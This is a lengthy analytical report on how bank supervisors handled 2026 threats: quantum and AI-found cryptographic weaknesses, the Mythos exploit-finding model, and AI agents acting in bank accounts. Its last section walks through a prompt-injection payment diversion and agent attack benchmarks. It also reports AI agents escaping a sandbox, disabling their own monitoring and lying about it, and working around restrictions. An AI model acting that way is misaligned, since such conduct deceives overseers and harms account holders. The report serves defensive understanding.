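- Take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four come round again.
- The pattern has length 4. Half of that is 2, and the second remainder is 4.
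- The numbers just below and just above 4 are 3 and 5, which are the prime factors of 15.

With larger numbers, the last step usually gives two numbers that each share a factor with the product, and a quick calculation extracts that factor. If it fails, one starts again with a number other than 7. The hard part is finding the length of the pattern, which can be enormous for a 617-digit number. Ordinary computers have no fast way to do this. A quantum computer can process a huge range of powers in a single combined state, whose parts reinforce or cancel each other so that a measurement reveals the length.

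Researchers used Shor's method to split 15 into 3 and 5 on a quantum computer in 2001, but splitting a 617-digit number would take a far larger and more reliable machine. A version of the method would also break elliptic-curve encryption, which many websites now use to agree on keys. In *Regulating for innovation*, the law firm Freshfields quotes the Bank of England's warning that quantum computing could make the public-key methods "underpinning the entire financial system" obsolete.

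A thief need not wait for the machine to begin stealing data:

1. The thief records the encrypted traffic between a customer and a bank, including the messages in which the two sides agree on a key.
2. Years later, the thief uses a quantum computer to work out the key from those messages.
3. With the key, the thief reads everything else in the recording.

Replacing the encryption does not protect traffic that a thief has already recorded. Freshfields describes such "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks as already under way. It is hard to say how common they are, because copying traffic can leave no trace at the bank.

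The cryptographer Michele Mosca pointed out that some of a bank's data is at risk if the number of years the data must stay secret, plus the number of years the bank needs to replace its encryption, is more than the number of years until a capable quantum computer arrives. For example, mortgage files might have to stay secret for 10 years, while the replacement takes 7 and the computer arrives in 12. A file that the bank sends under the old encryption in year 6 should then stay secret until year 16, but a thief who recorded it could read it from year 12.

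A bank therefore has to decide which data to protect first. As Sexton (2026) pointed out in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data*, a borrower's file holds a Social Security number, tax returns and bank statements, which stay sensitive for years. A payment instruction is less sensitive once the payment has gone through. But a thief with a quantum computer could forge the digital signatures that prove who sent an instruction, so banks must replace those signatures before such a machine exists. HSToday's *Report Outlines Practical Approach to Prioritising Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in Financial Services* describes a method for ranking bank systems in this way, published by Europol, the EU's police agency, and its partners.

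### The dates for replacing it

The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that Shor's method does not solve. NIST published its first three standards for it in August 2024. Banks have to find every place where they use the old methods, including their suppliers' software, and then change both ends of each connection. The payment network or cloud company at the other end therefore has to be ready too.

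Authorities have published many dates, but few of them bind banks.

| Issued by | Dates | Force for banks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Old public-key methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 | None directly |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Important federal systems move to new key exchange by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031 | None, unless a bank is a covered contractor |
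| G7 Cyber Expert Group, January 2026 | Migration between 2030 and 2035 | None |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Plans by 2028, priority systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 | Recommended, with the largest firms expected to go faster |
| EU member states' joint roadmap, June 2025 | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, most others by 2035 | Recommended |

The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, issued a statement on quantum risks in September 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *G7 CEG quantum roadmap* (2026). The group's January 2026 roadmap "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations" (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026). Reports differ on the roadmap's end date. PostQuantum (2026), a specialist website, gives a window of 2030 to 2035, while Quinn, in *G7 Sets 2034 Quantum Security Deadline*, gives 2034 as the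 latest date for firms to adopt quantum-resistant methods.

In 2026, two executive orders brought the US federal deadlines forward to 2030 after new research had lowered estimates of the computing power needed to break current codes, as Pape (2026) reported in *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines*. The dates do not apply to lenders, but Sexton notes that mortgage lenders and brokers under the Federal Trade Commission must already use encryption that meets "current cryptographic standards". Once NIST disallows a method, these firms will find it hard to argue that the method is still current.

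In February 2024 MAS advised banks to prepare for quantum computers by keeping an inventory of the encryption they use, deciding what to replace first, and building systems that can switch encryption methods without a redesign. It set no deadline. In November 2025 the HKMA announced plans for an index of how well Hong Kong's banks were preparing.

The detailed, binding rules that accompany DORA require each EU bank's encryption policy to provide for changing methods as code-breaking advances. The rules name no algorithm or year, so supervisors can apply them to quantum computers or any other new way of breaking codes.

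By the standard used for the earlier threats, the inventory MAS asked for is the first specific expectation on quantum computing, because an examiner can check whether a bank has one. It came about 30 years after Shor's paper, but that gap overstates the delay. Shor proved what a machine could do if someone built it, and for most of that time banks had no standard replacement cryptography to install. The guidance also came before any documented theft by quantum computer.

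Banks still seem to be at an early stage of preparing for quantum computers. In October 2025 the GFMA (2025), a global association of financial firms, was mapping which official bodies were working on the subject. A British industry group that works with the regulators has since issued guidance on how to start, according to Financial Institutions News' *New guidance on quantum-safe cryptographic practices*. In July 2026 the Financial Policy Committee was still telling firms that they "should begin planning now". It also asked them to map their use of encryption and find out how their most important suppliers were preparing.

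The Boston Consulting Group expects the post-quantum upgrade to cost UK banks between $625 million and $1.2 billion, and up to $25 billion worldwide, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026).

### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

All of these dates depend on guesses about when a quantum computer will arrive. In 2026 AI gave banks another reason to hurry, because a new mathematical idea can weaken a code without a quantum computer.

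In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most data once two sides have agreed on a key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Later in the year, Anthropic published four papers on mathematical advances made with AI. One advance concerned a problem underlying some of the new post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the advance was theoretical and that an attack would take too much computing power to be a practical threat, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

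The more serious findings were secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government ones. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

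On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for artificial intelligence. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). One possible explanation is that the NSA wrote its notice for national security systems. Their secrets may have to be kept for decades, so they are at risk even from an attack that is years away.

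The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Nobody had broken RSA with keys of the usual size, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. On December 8 the NSA pushed back, saying that it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to*.

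The two companies published a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered mathematical flaws in some of the methods that secure internet traffic. These flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's published papers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not mention a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

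They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a strong argument, since anyone with a capable enough model can look for the same flaws. The argument for secrecy is that publishing the details would help attackers while most systems still use the old methods. The two positions are compatible, because companies can keep looking for weaknesses without publishing what they find.

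But because the companies did not name the algorithms, a bank cannot check which of its systems are weak or fix those first. It can only replace everything faster. The replacements may also have flaws, since their mathematics has had less scrutiny than RSA's and AI is now being used to study it too. As precautions, a bank can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both, and build systems in which either can be replaced quickly.

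### How bank supervisors replied

The Bank of England was already urging firms to act quickly before the US warning. Clancy (2026) reported on November 30, in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, that the Bank had raised the matter at an industry roundtable. On December 1, Katharine Braddick, the head of the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority, told a parliamentary committee that banks and insurers should have contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption.

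The next day the Bank of England held the first meeting of its new Systemic Resilience Council, which brings together regulators and the heads of major banks and market infrastructure firms. The Bank told the firms to move to post-quantum methods as quickly as possible, according to two people cited by Reuters. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) noted that the regulators published no new deadline. The NCSC kept its dates of 2028, 2031 and 2035. Examiners cannot check whether a bank is moving "as quickly as possible" in the way they can check whether it has a contingency plan.

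Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. This suggests that the public timetable for banks may be too slow. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two companies are young and do not have decades of old software, cash machines and payment links to replace. But their plan is the best public clue to how seriously the people who have seen the findings take them.

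In the United States, Sexton was still waiting on December 4 to see whether the Federal Reserve would repeat the warnings at its meeting the following week. A proposed rule for federal contractors was due on December 19, with a deadline of the end of 2030 for adopting the new standards. The executive order behind the rule does not define which contractors it covers.

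## April–November 2026: Supervisors and AI that finds software flaws

On April 7, 2026, months before the cryptography warnings, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in widely used programs and turn them into working attacks. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks to warn them about the model, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). They were reacting to the developer's tests rather than to a theft. By contrast, US supervisors had taken more than eight years to respond to the Princeton demonstration of fake websites.

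### From a mistake in the code to an attack

A software flaw becomes dangerous to a bank in stages:

1. Someone finds a mistake in a program. If the program's maker does not know about it, security specialists call it a "zero-day", because the maker has had no days to fix it.
2. Someone writes an exploit, which uses the mistake to do something an attacker wants, such as reading another person's data. This can be much harder than finding the mistake, since many mistakes only make a program crash.
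3. The maker releases a corrected version, or patch. Attackers can compare it with the old version to see what was wrong, so the patch also shows them where to look.
4. Each user installs the patch. Banks usually test it first, because a bad update can stop payments.

A bank is most exposed between the third and fourth stages. Slow banks have had some protection because writing an exploit took time and rare skill. An AI model that writes exploits quickly removes much of that protection.

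### What Anthropic showed and what it held back

In June, five International Monetary Fund staff members summarised the test results in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). They reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and had gone undetected in more than a million automated tests.

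Mythos scored 84% on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, while the previous best model scored 15.2%. Anthropic's security team also used Mythos to compromise a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. In a controlled security test, the model broke out of a closed environment, e-mailed a researcher and then, without being asked, posted details of an exploit on public websites.

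Mythos's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking, so other developers could expect to reach it by improving their own models. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI announced cybersecurity models with broadly similar abilities.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Most of the flaws stayed secret while the software's makers worked on fixes. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI said in mid-April that over 99% were still unpatched.

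Some experts were unimpressed. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* quoted Alex Stamos, of the AI safety startup Corridor, who called the company's framing a "marketing schtick". The investor Ramez Naam thought Mythos was a fairly normal release, in line with the existing trend of progress. The security firm Aisle gave some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and these "recovered much of the same analysis". However, Aisle already knew which flaws to test, so it did not test whether the models could find them among millions of lines of code.

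The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos and reported on April 13 that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had managed without human help. But Mythos failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* concluded that Mythos's ability to break into a well-defended bank remained highly uncertain.

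*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This fits both the Firefox scores and Aisle's experiment. Supervisors could take only limited reassurance from the sceptics, because even on the earlier trend a model with the same ability would have arrived around November 2026, and a rule on bank software usually takes much longer than seven months to write.

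### The first two weeks

Bessent and Powell summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a meeting at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry event. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with US officials before the announcement, which makes Bessent and Powell's speed less surprising.

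Three days later, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks the same day.

On April 14 Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service met information security officials from financial firms in the same week.

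Supervisors in the European Union were calmer. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that three of them told Reuters they were not yet overly concerned and were assessing Mythos through their existing processes for cyber resilience. The European Central Bank and other supervisors asked banks whether they understood the threat and could respond to it. The EU could rely on existing processes more easily than the United States because DORA already required its financial firms to manage technology risks and its most important ones to undergo attack tests. Supervisors may have grown more concerned by May 18, when, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, the ECB called on euro-area banks to prepare for attacks that exploit the flaws Mythos had exposed. ThreatCluster gives only a one-line summary, which is thin evidence for the wording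 of that call.

In Britain, a group of regulators and financial firms convened by the Bank of England discussed the new models on April 22 and concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). That judgement was generous, since the industry was assessing itself only two weeks after the announcement. The regulators' CBEST summary, published three months earlier, had not reported an end to basic weaknesses, and slow patching had been a recurring one. Days before the meeting, Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, had called Mythos a serious threat to the global banking system.

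### The pause in US examinations

In May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber-related examinations of the largest banks, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The article relied on unnamed sources, and the OCC declined to comment. The sources said banks needed time to strengthen their systems and supervisors needed time to learn what the new models could do. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos.

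The first reason is that a cyber examination takes up the time of the same specialists who have to fix the flaws. By May the banks had a long list of repairs, and Dimon said that JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" working on it full time. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, said that most institutions had no system for handling so many findings and no one clearly responsible for how quickly each was fixed (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected rivals to match the model within six to 12 months, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. On that estimate, a bank that spent a month preparing for examiners could lose up to a sixth of the time it had to make repairs before then.

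The second reason, that examiners who do not yet understand a new kind of attack may well ask the wrong questions, is more debatable. Examiners did not need to understand Mythos to ask whether a bank kept a complete list of its software, how long it took to install urgent patches, or how many of its systems no longer received patches from their makers. These questions matter more when exploits become easier to develop, and supervisors could have kept them while dropping the rest of the examination.

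The officials' defenders said that examiners were still in contact with the banks and that a delay did not mean less oversight. That is plausible for the largest banks, where supervisors work all year round. But this contact is private, so outsiders could not tell whether any bank had fallen behind. The pause was the supervisors' only early step that directly changed banks' obligations, and it reduced them.

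### Banks without the model

Anthropic limited access to the model, so the banks that already had the largest security teams benefited first. JPMorgan was a founding member of Glasswing. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup also had access by about April 20, while senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European institution that did. Some US banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. At the end of May, Bailey said that UK banks had still not worked out access. He argued that countries' financial systems were too closely connected for each country to take a separate approach.

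Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, wanted access to Mythos but thought it was right to limit access for the time being. He said Mythos was not causing panic at his bank. Others objected to the restriction. Rob Thomas of IBM, which was not part of Glasswing, argued that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". Jim Zemlin, whose Linux Foundation supports freely available software and was part of the programme, wanted access to the best tools to be evenly distributed. Scheetz defended the restriction as a rare example of defenders receiving a new capability well before attackers.

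Scheetz's argument is stronger for April, because a public release would have given criminals exploits while nearly all the flaws were unpatched. It does not explain why a mid-sized bank in Ohio or Frankfurt should get access later than a large one in New York. One answer is that smaller banks mostly run other companies' software, so they benefit when those companies find and fix flaws. Broadridge, a large supplier to financial firms, joined Glasswing in June. But a patch helps only after the bank, or another supplier acting for it, installs it.

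Access also depended on the US government. In early June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and a more constrained version called Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic cut off all customers. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The order applied to Anthropic, not to banks, but any bank that had begun to rely on either model to check its software lost access for weeks. It was the only binding order in these months that responded directly to the new models' abilities.

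In August, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reported that executives at American community banks wanted regulatory standards to account for the extra risk their banks carry as they rely on outside suppliers. In 2005, by contrast, most of the trade associations that wrote to the FDIC had opposed any guidance. Attitudes may have changed because the new standards would apply mainly to suppliers. A community bank has little power to make a large technology company patch faster, but the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve can examine the services of significant suppliers directly.

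### The IMF staff's argument and the Financial Stability Board's

Adrian and colleagues wrote for finance ministries and central banks, and their views are not official IMF positions. They argued that the main danger is the scale of attacks, more than new types of attack. Banks share operating systems, cloud companies and payment networks, so one flaw can expose many banks at once.

Suppose 300 banks use the same flawed program for remote access. If criminals must write a separate attack for each bank, the first victim might lose money in March and the tenth in May, so a supervisor who learns of the first theft can warn the other banks. If an AI model attacks all 300 overnight, the first and largest losses come at the same time, so a warning after the first loss is too late.

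Evidence that attacks are getting faster predates Mythos. CrowdStrike, which sells defences against such attacks, reported that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network, 65% less than the year before. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in a real attack has also fallen sharply since 2018.

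The authors therefore put more weight on limiting the damage intruders can do once inside than on keeping them out. They recommended technical controls that stop an intruder from moving between systems, tested recovery plans, and defences that work at machine speed. They also thought that governments had to intervene, because banks have too little reason to pay for security that mainly protects others. This familiar economic argument fits shared software well, because a bank that reports a flaw to its supplier helps all the supplier's other customers, who pay nothing for it.

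The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the largest economies, worked on how financial firms should use AI, a broader subject that overlaps only partly with how they should defend themselves against attackers who use it. Anthropic was also briefing the FSB on Mythos by May. In April Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that an FSB committee she leads was preparing a report on sound practices for adopting AI (Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). The report was out for consultation by July 7, and she expected a final version later in the year as a product of the US presidency of the G20 (Bowman (2026), in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). FSB reports bind banks only if national authorities adopt them.

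### Warren's letter and the supervisors' reply

On June 3 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent that the Treasury had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access to the model. She argued that the government was meanwhile weakening the supervision that could make banks fix their flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, had lost almost a third of its workforce.

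Warren's sharpest point concerned the rule on unsafe practices that the OCC and FDIC had proposed and have since adopted. Under it, examiners could act only if material harm was likely, and she doubted that they could show this for flaws that had been discovered but not yet exploited, the situation that Mythos created in April.

The final rule partly answers Warren's objection, because the agencies set a lower bar for findings than for enforcement orders and singled out poor patch management. An examiner could therefore probably criticise a bank that leaves a critical, publicly known flaw open for months. It would be harder to criticise a bank whose patching is adequate today but too slow for attackers with better tools, because the examiner would be relying on a forecast of harm. The objection still holds for enforcement orders.

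Staff numbers also matter. The OCC had about 2,071 examiners for 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). They review each bank's technology, including its cyber defences, every 12 to 18 months. A bank that passed its review in March 2026 might not face another until September 2027, by which time the tools available to attackers will have changed several times.

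Bowman had set out the supervisors' position in April. She said that the Federal Reserve was concentrating on material financial risks and the problems that lead banks to fail. She also said that banks were relying on existing risk management frameworks and that any response had to adapt as the technology changed. There is a serious argument against detailed rules, because a rule written around Mythos in April would have been out of date by June. That argument is weaker for rules on patching, identity checks and recovery plans, which banks need whichever model an attacker uses.

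On September 29 Bowman returned to the subject in *Opening remarks by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman*, a speech to community bankers in Colorado. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, she told them to start with the basics: an up-to-date list of their systems, phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, strong access controls, and a sound process for finding and patching flaws. She acknowledged that this work can burden small banks and said that the Federal Reserve was adjusting its technology examinations to reflect new threats. Campbell (2026) reported that she wanted boards and managers to be active in preventing incidents, but wanted oversight to vary with a bank's size and complexity.

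The advice was sensible, but it came in a speech, which is weaker than guidance and gives examiners no new standard. The table shows that little of the official activity created new standards.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect on banks |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | Private warning to take precautions |
| April 10 | Bank of Canada meets major banks | Discussion |
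| Mid-April | South Korean supervisor meets firms' security officials | Review of risks |
| April 22 | Bank of England's industry group meets | Statement that the industry is prepared |
| May | Federal Reserve and OCC pause some examinations | Fewer demands on the largest banks for a time |
| June | IMF staff publish recommendations | None directly |
| By July 7 | Financial Stability Board consults on sound AI practices | None until national authorities adopt them |
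| July 16 | US agencies issue a joint statement on sensitive information | New duties for the agencies, not the banks |
| September 29 | Bowman speaks to community banks | Advice on basic defences |

Under the July statement, examiners will review the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to the agencies' own systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). The statement puts no new requirement on banks. The change was a reasonable precaution, because a file describing a bank's unpatched weaknesses would be very useful to a thief, and it also met a request from the banks. The two US documents of 2026 that dealt with AI more directly concern banks' own use of it. They are the revised guidance on models from April and the state examiners' questions that Pape described in September.

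In the meantime, banks still had to meet security standards that the federal agencies adopted long before Mythos, which require them to protect customer information against "any anticipated threats or hazards". After the meeting of April 7, large US banks could not easily claim that they had not anticipated this threat. Supervisors therefore already had a legal basis for acting on a demonstration, but they had not yet said what the standards required of a bank's patching.

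### The PHP flaws of October

The first widely publicised test came on October 21, 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with models from OpenAI and Google, both competitors of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's October report *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* The fixes came six and a half months after the Mythos announcement, at the early end of the window Amodei had given banks.

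The researchers found the flaws before any known attacker did, but word leaked early. Many people feared that criminals with AI would write exploits faster than website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December article *PHP2Shell postmortem*. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that attackers had successfully exploited a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by October 26, but it found no reports of mass exploitation.

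A website owner therefore had at most five days between the fix and the first confirmed attacks. Supervisors can publish an expectation in that time. In April 2014, three days after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, the FFIEC issued a statement that it expected banks to patch the software as soon as possible. Supervisors can only urge banks to hurry with such a statement, though. How fast banks can patch depends on their existing practices, which depend partly on what examiners asked of them in earlier years.

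The flaws were not exploited on a mass scale and caused no known wave of thefts from banks. Banks' payment systems seldom run on PHP, though their public websites or suppliers' customer portals may. The lack of mass attacks is weak evidence on whether the supervisors' meetings in April helped, because website owners outside bank supervision escaped them too. The fast release of the fixes and the temporary restrictions are better explanations. Six months of repairs at the largest banks may have helped them install the fixes quickly, but nobody has published figures on how long banks took.

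Such figures would be the most useful thing an examiner could ask for. The OCC's June report calls for "timely patch management", and Bowman's September advice was similar. Suppose one bank installed the PHP fixes on October 22 and another on November 10. The second bank could call 20 days timely, and by the standards of a few years ago it would have had a good case. The examiner has no published number of days to cite in response.

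## 2025–December 2026: AI agents in banks and in customers' accounts

Banks and their customers were starting to use AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as logging in or paying, with limited human direction. Banks run agents to answer customers, check identities or process payments. Some customers give their bank password to an AI assistant made by another company and ask it to pay bills or find a better savings rate.

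A bank can test its own agent, restrict what it does and switch it off, but it has no contract with the maker of a customer's agent and may not know that one has logged in. By December 2026 US supervisors had written a fair amount about banks' own agents and very little about customers' agents. Banks had dealt with customers' agents themselves by blocking them.

### How an agent goes wrong

The failure most like a traditional attack is prompt injection, in which someone puts text where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell an instruction from mere content. An attack on a customer's agent could run as follows:

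1. The customer asks the agent to pay this month's bills.
2. The agent opens the customer's e-mail and finds an invoice from a criminal. A line in white letters on a white background tells AI assistants that the electricity company has a new account number.
3. The model takes the line for part of its task.
4. The agent logs in with the customer's password and pays the electricity bill into the criminal's account.

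The criminal never learns the password or sends the customer to a fake page. To the bank, the attack looks much like those of 2009, in which malware changed a payment inside the customer's browser. The remedy from that time, asking the customer to confirm the payee and amount on a different device, still works unless the agent also controls that device or the customer approves without looking.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by carrying an instruction too far. Suppose a customer tells an agent to earn as much interest as possible, and on the 30th it moves the whole balance into an account that requires a month's notice for withdrawals. The rent payment bounces on the 1st, although the transfer was within the agent's permissions and served its goal. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, pointed out that such actions are hard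 to spot in real time and that the damage can grow if the agent keeps working in a bank's systems. Limits on individual actions are therefore not enough. In a foreword to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, Bryan Zhang, whose organisation helped to write the paper, asked whether firms control "intended outcomes" as well as permitted actions.

Shared passwords create a different problem. An agent that logs in with a customer's own details can do everything the customer can, including things it does not need to do. If the agent's maker stores its customers' passwords, a thief who breaks in gets all of them. Agents also weaken the monitoring that US supervisors made compulsory in 2011, which looks for behaviour unusual for the customer. An agent may log in at 3 a.m., click faster than a person and add three new payees in a minute. A bank that blocks such activity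 will stop many honest customers, but it will miss thieves if it allows it.

Banks' own agents are safer in this respect because the bank decides what each one can access, but the bank can make mistakes. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks on such projects, warned that wrong permissions could let an agent change documents or read data it should not, and that agents could enter task loops that are hard to detect and undo. It also warned that employees may trust an agent's output too much and approve it without checking. This is a serious risk because human approval is the usual safeguard against the others.

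Agents may also pass mistakes to one another. *American Banker*'s opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by Galileo AI, which makes tools for testing AI systems, that one compromised agent had corrupted 87% of the decisions that depended on it within four hours. The article does not describe the set-up, so the figure is of little use for predicting what would happen in a bank. But the mechanism is plausible. For example, one agent could record a false address, and a second agent, working correctly, could use it to approve a new card.

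### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested agents on simulated bank tasks since 2024, when Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a test environment called AgentDojo. In its banking tests, an agent can read bills, list transactions and send money from a fictional account. The researchers ask it to do something ordinary, such as pay a bill, and hide an attacker's instruction in a file or transaction it has to read. They then check whether the agent did what the customer asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

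In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, used this environment to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time on a set of office tasks. The institute's staff and British colleagues then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the office tasks also worked in the other settings, including banking. In another part of the tests, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

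Newer models resist these particular attacks better, so the 81% is a poor guide to how an agent would perform in late 2026. The increase from 11% is more useful to a supervisor. A bank that tests its agent only against published attacks could report a low failure rate and still be easy to rob, because criminals can write new ones.

Later in 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, tested agents that make payments. In a simulated market, customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a builder, exchanged messages with businesses' agents, and paid the one they chose. Some businesses tried to manipulate them, for example with invented awards or hidden instructions. With three of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the hidden instructions diverted all the payments to the dishonest businesses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. The money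 was imaginary, and no bank checked the payments. But because the models differed, a bank would need to know which model a customer's agent runs on to judge the risk, and it usually cannot tell from a login.

### Incidents up to December 2026

In October 2026 large US banks were detecting and deleting AI agents that acted in customers' accounts without the banks' permission, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, which relays a report by Axios, adds that some agents had tried to make transactions and that at least one had telephoned a bank. The banks could not easily tell whether they were dealing with an agent or a person, or whether an agent was following orders or acting on its own. Many of the customers had presumably asked for what the agents were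 doing, so these reports are evidence of access that the banks had not authorised, rather than of theft.

The same month, CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to hack South Korean banks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Reuters). Because the attacker was using the agent, stricter rules for the agents that banks and their customers use would not have prevented the attack.

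AI companies have meanwhile disclosed misconduct by their own agents:

- By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* Its agents were also involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anand and colleagues.
- On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.
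- On October 9 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

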